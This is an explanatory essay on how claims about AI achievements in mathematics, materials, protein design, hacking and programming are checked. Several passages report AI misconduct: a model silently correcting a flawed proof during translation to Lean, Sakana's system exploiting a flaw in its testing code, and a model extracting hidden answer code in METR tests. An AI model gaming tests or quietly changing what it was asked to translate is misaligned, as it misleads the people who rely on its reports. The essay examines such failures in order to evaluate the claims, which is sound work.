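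Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a much simpler case. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the proof the model was supposed to translate was still wrong.

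The Navier–Stokes paper differs from its Lean code in subtler ways. One lemma bounds the size of an equation's solution using the derivatives of a given function. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it requires m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs add up one term for every point on an infinite two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the term for a point at distance r shrinks like 1/r³, and in the Lean code it shrinks like 1/r⁴. The number of grid points at about distance r grows in proportion to r, so the paper's total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², over whole numbers r. That sum is finite, so the paper's stronger estimate looks right, but Lean did not check it.

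The second mismatch, in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, is larger. The bound in the Lean code depends on a quantity that does not appear in the paper's version, and its proof uses a different argument. Neither bound can easily be derived from the other.

None of this undermines the theorem that the fluid can blow up, because the Lean proof uses its own estimates rather than the paper's stronger ones. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their finding means that Lean's acceptance of the code does not guarantee that the paper is right, so a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work has to check the lemma first.

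Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, in general, translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully into Lean is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, in every case. Their argument rules out a translation method that always works, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code. The researchers did so themselves, and when they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

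### Checking by understanding

Specialists can still check a proof by reading it, as mathematicians have for centuries. If the proof is short enough to understand, they can confirm the result without trusting Lean or the company that announced it. The nine mathematicians who vouched for OpenAI's unit distance result provided such a proof.

Something similar happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to set n true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced this to 2^(δn) for various fractions δ, and the hypothesis was that δ cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm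 for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The title means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

Running such an algorithm cannot confirm the claim, which is about arbitrarily large values of n, so somebody has to check the proof. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A bug in Lean could not explain why people then reached the same conclusion by arguments they could follow. The simpler proofs also help researchers see what else has to change, because many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis.

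AI can also help people check human proofs. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that Vakil had planned to wait another year, and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with help from various AI models.

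These reports are easier to verify than the draft. If a model points to a faulty step, a specialist can examine that step without reading all 940 pages. If the models had reported no errors, that would have been much weaker evidence, because a model can overlook an error. The episode shouldn't embarrass Masullo. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready, and authors normally get to fix problems like these before the public sees them.

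### Does an unreadable proof have value?

Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians disagree about how much a proof that long is worth. Those who value it point out that it settles whether the theorem is true. Many published theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them now hold without that condition. Hales, who values mathematics most for its reliability, sees formal proof as a way to protect that reliability. A Lean proof can also be more trustworthy than a readable one, because referees get tired and miss sign errors.

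The main objection is that mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to hold up, but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that extracting the ideas would take years. According to Torres, Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. One was a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and another was a readable but incomplete proof about Navier–Stokes. Tao ranked the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, as the least digested.

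Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), written a week before the Riemann announcement. He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he will not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

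By that standard, mathematicians know very little of the mathematics they use. Few have worked through Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most accept it because experts do. A Lean check is easier to test than a referee's judgment because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat it, though Friedman is right that doing so would not teach him any number theory.

Aaronson and Hales could both be right, because Aaronson is asking for an explanation and Hales for certainty. How much the lack of an explanation matters depends partly on how long it lasts. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, and Rubinstein confirmed it too. This version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length but still far too long to read like a paper.

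Rubinstein has also begun a written explanation with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and lists the published results that the Lean code uses, so number theorists can start with mathematics they already know. Readers cannot yet check the proof from the draft alone, because the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the draft does not prove, and Rubinstein relies on the Lean code for some of the steps.

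## Is the result new, and how much of it did the AI do?

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or that an AI found it without help. The answer may already have been published, as the ten Erdős solutions announced in October 2025 had been. It may also depend on someone's unpublished idea, or on months of advice from an expert who knew which approach was likely to work.

| Possible error in an announcement | Main check | What the check can miss |
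|---|---|---|
| Somebody had already published the result | Search the literature for the idea as well as the problem's name, and ask specialists | Papers in other languages or with different terminology |
| The result relies on a person's unpublished idea | Compare dated drafts, emails, talks and code | Conversations that nobody recorded |
| Experts guided the AI | Read all the prompts, attempts and human decisions | Ideas that reached the model through its training data |

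A researcher can create a dated record of her work without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different string. If she posts the string today and the file next year, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that she had the file when she posted the string. The string does not show whether the idea in the file was hers.

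Logs need to be complete to be useful. A company could publish every word of one successful conversation and still mislead readers if it left out a thousand failed attempts, or the earlier conversation in which an expert found the right approach.

### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced its "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. The best-known test came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in protein shells. A shell needs a tail to enter a bacterium, and it takes that tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Penadés wanted to know why the same pieces of DNA turn up in many species.

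Penadés's team had found, but not yet published, that the shells can use tails from different phages and that the tail determines which species they can enter. When Penadés put the question to the co-scientist, it ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses within two days. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. The BBC reported in its headline that AI had cracked in two days a problem that took scientists years.

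Much of the answer was already public. The team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA spread by taking phage tails, and New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had received it. In 2023 the researchers thought the shells could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that the shells also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist, adding that the system had put the bits together.

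The co-scientist therefore did more than look up an answer, but people who already knew the answer chose the question and the paper it started from. Comparing its two days with the years Penadés's team took is also unfair, because the team spent much of that time on experiments to find out whether the idea was true, and the co-scientist did no experiments.

Google also promoted drug candidates the system had suggested for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. A literature search was enough to check that claim.

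### First Proof

First Proof, the set of ten research questions with unpublished solutions, was designed to control for these problems in advance. Eleven mathematicians, including Martin Hairer, Lauren Williams and Daniel Spielman, drew the questions from their own work and had proved each answer in about five pages or less. They published the questions and encrypted answers online in February 2026 and released the key about a week later, so nobody could suspect them of changing the answers after seeing the entries.

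The organisers counted a question as solved only if an AI produced a proof at the standard of a research paper, with precise citations and no mathematical ideas from people. They could not watch the companies work, so they had to rely on each company's description of what its staff had done.

| System | Questions solved | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, tried by the organisers | 2 (numbers 9 and 10) | One prompt per question |
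| OpenAI's internal model | 5 that OpenAI thought likely to be correct (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), after it gave up its claim to number 2 | Staff supplied no proof ideas, but asked for more detail after experts' comments, passed text between the model and ChatGPT, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, according to most of the experts consulted (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) | None while it was solving the problems, according to Google DeepMind |

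The experts Google DeepMind consulted disagreed about question 8. Aletheia gave no answer to the other four questions, so experts didn't have to search four more long proofs for mistakes. OpenAI admitted that its method, developed in a one-week sprint, was far from ideal.

If all these proofs are correct, the two companies together solved eight of the ten questions. That was a strong result in early 2026, but ten questions are too few to rank the systems. A system that solves six of ten could have an underlying success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

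Even these questions were not entirely new. The organisers learned that a proof very similar to their answer to number 9 already existed, and an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch for number 1, though the public models still failed on that question. If specialists can overlook a published proof that answers their own question, a company's statement that it found no earlier solution is weak evidence of novelty unless the company describes how it searched.

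### What OpenAI proved about fluids

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

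The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one settles it. In A and B, a fluid with a smooth start and no outside force stays smooth forever. In C and D, the motion can break down for some smooth start and some smooth outside force. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern a pattern that repeats in every direction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D, with a Lean version. The proof settles the prize problem but does not decide whether the motion can break down with no outside force.

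It is easy to find a force that makes a fluid break down if the force does not have to be smooth. A mathematician can choose a motion u whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and solve for the force f, but f normally becomes infinite too. It is hard to find a motion whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. In OpenAI's solution, a fluid initially at rest develops a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

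### The people who developed the method

Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University had been working towards such a solution for years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown, but the pair constructed one by hand. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into an "infinite cascade" that breaks down.

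By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, the case where ν is zero. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize problem. The remaining step was to make the combined force smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took that step for the Euler equations and two related systems. They worked together privately and used several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

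OpenAI's paper cites the earlier work too. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls OpenAI's strategy "closely related" to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

### The dispute over credit

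The two AI-assisted projects collided within a few days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
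| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster | Both, though they describe the talks differently |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results just before midnight | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI holds a press call and releases its proof | Public record |

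Buckmaster says he wrote to OpenAI to explain that he and Alpöge were collaborating personally, without any agreement between their employers. On 6 September he spoke twice with Sébastien Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician. By his account, they first told him that the model had only been given the problem statement, but he learned during the conversation that a team had been involved, that the model had started with easier problems and that Codex had written the prompt he was shown.

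Buckmaster also reports two offers. In the first, OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the day after he and Alpöge published theirs on Euler. In the second, Buckmaster would write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, crediting OpenAI's model but leaving out Alpöge, whose job at Anthropic was the obstacle. Buckmaster refused both and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as it proposed. He says the reply was, "Why would you ruin your career?"

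OpenAI says that in the same contacts it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority. It says it also offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a commentary by an anonymous Belgian researcher who knows Buckmaster slightly, Bubeck called the accusations false and inflammatory. The evidence about the calls therefore consists of one person's detailed account and a general denial.

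Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that on the press call OpenAI put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars". Bubeck said of the other team, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, adds that OpenAI solved the Euler problem quite differently, but that its Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. Sam Altman wrote on X that the approaches "appear to be different". Both descriptions can be accurate if the proofs share a strategy and differ in detail, but people who read only Altman's post would not learn about the shared strategy.

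Some early coverage went out of date within hours. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean code that Buckmaster and Alpöge had published. OpenAI's announcement the same day included a written proof and Lean code.

The similarity does not show that OpenAI copied anything. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster saw the use of an outside force as a warning sign because few people were working on that approach. But the official problem includes two versions with a force, and OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to them.

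OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted its effort. The Belgian commentary distinguishes between using someone's confidential drafts, which would be a serious breach, and hearing that a particular strategy works. Hearing that would still have been valuable to OpenAI, which could immediately put thousands of agents on the strategy. How much the rumour revealed is unknown. OpenAI recalls hearing only that two Millennium problems had been solved, while Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that the company had information about their progress. Dated prompts would show when OpenAI first directed agents towards a smooth force and what it told them.

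Prompts cannot show whether the model was trained on the pair's work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work before its release, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. De-identified data has no names attached but may still contain the mathematics. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data, and he accuses nobody of it. An independent auditor with access to the training data could search it for his drafts.

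A similar allegation concerns the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, repeats a report that they believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew on their ChatGPT discussions when it proved that a "non-sofic" group exists, an important result in group theory. Torres suggests that the two cases form a pattern, but two unproven suspicions are not enough to establish one.

### The mathematicians' letters

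Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text and their names: Avila, Bhargava, Birkar, Deligne, Deng, Donaldson, Duminil-Copin, Figalli, Hairer, Huh, Kontsevich, Lindenstrauss, Lions, Maynard, McMullen, Mori, Ngô, Okounkov, Scholze, Smirnov, Tao, Viazovska, Villani, Werner and Zelmanov.

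The medallists write that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that companies use such problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians solve them to gain "conceptual understanding and insight". They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The declaration does not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes. It calls on mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but makes no specific demands, such as a pause or a rule about publishing prompts.

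By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The article includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and argues that a community can learn to understand an AI's proof together.

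Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems. He did not want to suggest that the second group had the wrong temperament. He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free early access to models but has never paid him.

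Press reports also cite a statement by hundreds of mathematicians, separate from the medallists' declaration. It is probably the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, written by current and former mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The letter is about a Caltech event where teams would use $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI to work on research problems. It accuses AI companies of "research misconduct" and of leaving mathematicians to verify the companies' results without pay. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*, reports that OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor that week.

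Another possible source of the phrase is the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that launched in the same week. Its 808 members, listed in *Members*, promise not to work for commercial AI companies or publish AI-written mathematics. After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, the group issued its own protest, the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed an earlier document, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which dates from 2 June and so cannot be a response to the Navier–Stokes dispute.

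### One prompt or a year of guidance

A result from a single prompt is good evidence of what other users could get from the same system. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture comes close to this, since the model generated the mathematics in one attempt. A result that took months of expert guidance shows what that expert and the system can do together, which may be far more than either could do alone. Buckmaster and Alpöge, for example, worked through the literature with AI for most of a year before making rapid progress in August.

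However, the time people spend on a result is a poor measure of how much they contributed to it. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most "horrendous" he had ever read, and the two then worked around the clock to understand it. Much of their effort went into explaining a proof that a model had already found.

OpenAI reports no case of a person supplying a mathematical idea for its Navier–Stokes proof, but its staff made several important decisions. They chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler success and gave those agents the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to others. According to the company, about 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens for this proof, out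 of about 300 billion that the system used across all the problems it tried.

One way to measure how much guidance helped is to remove it. A tester could give the co-scientist Penadés's question without the 2023 paper, or give a model an expert's problem without the expert's hints, and repeat each test several times. If the system succeeds nine times in ten with the hint and once in ten without it, much of its success depends on the hint. The tester needs the original version of the model, because a newer one may have learned the published answer. For Navier–Stokes, a single repetition would cost millions of dollars.

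A fair statement of credit lets readers see who contributed what without such a test. For the Navier–Stokes result, it might read as follows:

- **Strategy:** Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng developed the approach on which the proof builds.
- **Closest earlier result:** Buckmaster and Alpöge, with help from several AI models, were the first to prove breakdown with a smooth force for the Euler equations.
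- **Reason for starting:** OpenAI began after hearing a rumour connected with their work.
- **AI's contribution:** About 10,000 agents found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version in another 17 hours.
- **Human contribution:** Named members of staff chose the problems, directed the agents and combined their ideas.
- **Attempts and cost:** The statement gives the number of problems tried, the number solved and the computing cost.
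- **Unknown:** Training data may have included material from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of OpenAI's products.

OpenAI has published much of this information, but its paper lists only "OpenAI" as the author. The Belgian commentary objects that readers therefore cannot tell which people contributed which ideas. The full prompts and agent logs, with dates, would let outsiders check the rest.

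## How are claims about science, hacking and software work checked?

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, but for claims about science, hacking or work, someone has to gather the evidence separately, by making a material in a laboratory, letting a model attack a test network, or timing people at their jobs for months. These checks usually cost more than checking a proof with Lean, and the outcome often depends on what the tester counts as success.

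### The new materials of 2023

On 29 November 2023 the journal *Nature* published two papers about finding new materials with AI. In one, Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals are stable. It produced 2.2 million candidates and classed about 380,000 as the most stable. The company compared this output to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. In the other, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

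GNoME's neural network estimates the energy of a proposed crystal, and a slower physics calculation checks the promising ones. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other known compounds. Suppose a crystal has an energy of −2.0 units per atom, and the lowest-energy mixture of known compounds with the same atoms has −1.9. The crystal passes because breaking it up would take energy. But the calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly regular arrangement of atoms. Chemists make many such crystals in furnaces, where heat tends to mix the atoms, so a crystal that passes remains a candidate until somebody makes it.

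Google DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict correctly, but the 736 are only about 0.2% of the 380,000. They are also weak evidence about the rest, because chemists had chosen them for their own reasons.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined part of the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They suggested calling the entries "compounds" rather than "materials", since a material should have some use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed again to the crystals that other laboratories had made. Cheetham and Seshadri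 had mainly disputed the interpretation, and a stable compound is not necessarily useful.

The objection to the A-Lab was more serious. To identify a powder, chemists scatter X-rays off it and compare the resulting pattern with those they expect from each possible arrangement of atoms. The A-Lab did this automatically. Robert Palgrave of University College London questioned its results on social media soon after publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then reviewed the lab's reported successes one by one in *PRX Energy* (2024) and concluded that it had made no new materials.

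They found that the software often matched the patterns badly and that the predictions ignored disorder. For example, a predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regularly alternating positions. If the metals actually share those positions at random, the powder may be an alloy that chemists have known for decades.

Ceder's team replied that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but that its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did mix, heat and test powders with little human help. That supports the claim about automation but doesn't show that the materials were new. Claims of novelty were also disputed in the case of OpenAI's posts about the Erdős problems.

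### Proteins from a general-purpose model

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a preprint on designing proteins with its GPT-6 models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and many drugs work by attaching to proteins. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models, while OpenAI's are general-purpose models that reason in words and write code. A company called Onava made the designed proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) and a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026), report the main results.

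| Task for the GPT-6 model | Starting point or outside help | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Design the shapes of small proteins that attach to five human targets | One specialised model wrote the amino-acid sequences; two others chose which designs to test | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |
| Write new sequences for a known protein structure | The structure | 85% for one target, 62% for another |
| Redesign the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | Nanobodies that already bound | 128 of 182 (70%) |
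| Redesign fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | Antibodies that already bound | 179 of 272 (66%) |

The first result attracted the most attention because the model did not start from a protein that already worked. However, it is hard to say how much of the 10.9% is due to GPT-6.2, the version OpenAI used, because the specialised models rejected weak candidates before Onava made anything. The percentage therefore covers only designs that had passed their filters. A fairer test of GPT-6.2's contribution would use the same filters, laboratory and targets for its shapes and a specialised model's shapes.

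The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* begins, "GPT-6 models design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code." The next sentence reports binding across five targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, wrote the sequences that bound those targets. Both sentences in the summary are accurate, but a reader who puts them together will probably think that GPT-6.2 wrote those sequences.

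"Binding" also covers a wide range of results. Chemists use the dissociation constant, K, to measure how tightly two molecules bind. If a designed protein is at concentration c and far outnumbers its target, it occupies a fraction c/(c + K) of the target molecules. At a concentration of 100 nanomolar, a protein with a K of 1 nanomolar occupies 99% of its target, and one with a K of 10,000 nanomolar occupies 1%. A sensitive test might detect binding in both cases. Faisal notes that the preprint gives no such constants, and no data on whether the proteins are toxic or do anything useful once attached. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

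凤凰网 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. This suggests that specialised models are still better, but the two studies used different targets and tests. Three of OpenAI's five targets, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, were also in the RFdiffusion study, and these three produced only nine of OpenAI's 35 successes. The other 26 came from IL-17A and VEGF-A. An average over five targets therefore depends heavily on which targets a company picks.

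OpenAI did better in some computer-only tests. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can design a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs from its latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model behind the first laboratory result, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report, on a protein model it developed with the company Retro Biosciences, that such tests "are often of limited value", because a model that scores better may not be more useful in practice.

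The models were weakest at predicting a protein's full shape from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. Choosing which designs to make requires this kind of prediction, which helps explain why OpenAI used ESMFold2 as a filter.

### Claude Mythos and the hacking tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software.

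Outsiders could not check most of this at first, because Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws. It published hashes of its reports on some of these flaws as a dated record. Anthropic partly estimated the total by extrapolating from 198 of the model's reports that human experts had reviewed. The experts mostly agreed with the model's ratings of how serious the flaws were. A sample of 198 is large enough if it is typical of the rest, but the estimate is too high if the experts saw the most convincing reports first.

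Critics also objected to a headline success rate from Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser. Most of the successes depended on a few bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. The small number of bugs is a stronger objection than the fixes, which don't invalidate the test because the model did succeed while the bugs were there. Suppose a model succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts and uses the same two bugs every time. Without those bugs its success rate might be close to zero, so the 70 successes are weak evidence of how it would do on other software.

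Tests on other targets can address that objection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests with access provided by Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them.

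The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but they don't show that it could break into a well-protected company. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Quinn, reporting the same evaluation for the Scottish technology site Digit, wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was as threatening as Anthropic claimed.

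Results also depended on spending. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that the model got further when AISI let it generate more text, which costs more money. Without knowing the budget, readers can therefore learn little from a success rate about what a particular attacker could afford.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities", although AISI had tested a different version of the model. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones", because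 a model with a steady 45% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months. That raised the estimated yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to almost six. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The tests therefore showed how quickly the models were improving, even though they included no defenders.

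### A system that cheated on its own test

Software seems easier to check, since anyone can run it. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrote programs for Nvidia chips. Sakana said the new versions often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. It published the code, and users on X soon tried it. One found that a program listed as roughly 150 times faster was about three times slower.

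The system had found a flaw in the testing code that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers, so a program could appear very fast without doing the work. Sakana acknowledged the problem, apologised and said it would revise its paper. Its staff had believed a faulty measurement and published a surprising result before looking hard for a mistake.

A reader could have become suspicious without running the code, because there is a limit to how fast a chip can move data. If a program has to read 8 gigabytes from a chip's main memory, and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the program needs at least four thousandths of a second. If a developer reports a tenth of that time, either the program skipped some of the data or the timer was wrong.

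Newer models exploit tests too. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the score depended heavily on how it detected and counted the cheating. Counting those attempts as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, but counting them all as failures might miss tasks the model could have solved honestly.

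### Are programmers faster with AI?

Even if a model writes good code, programmers may not finish sooner, because they still have to write instructions, wait, and correct the output. In 2025 METR measured the overall effect in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

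The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

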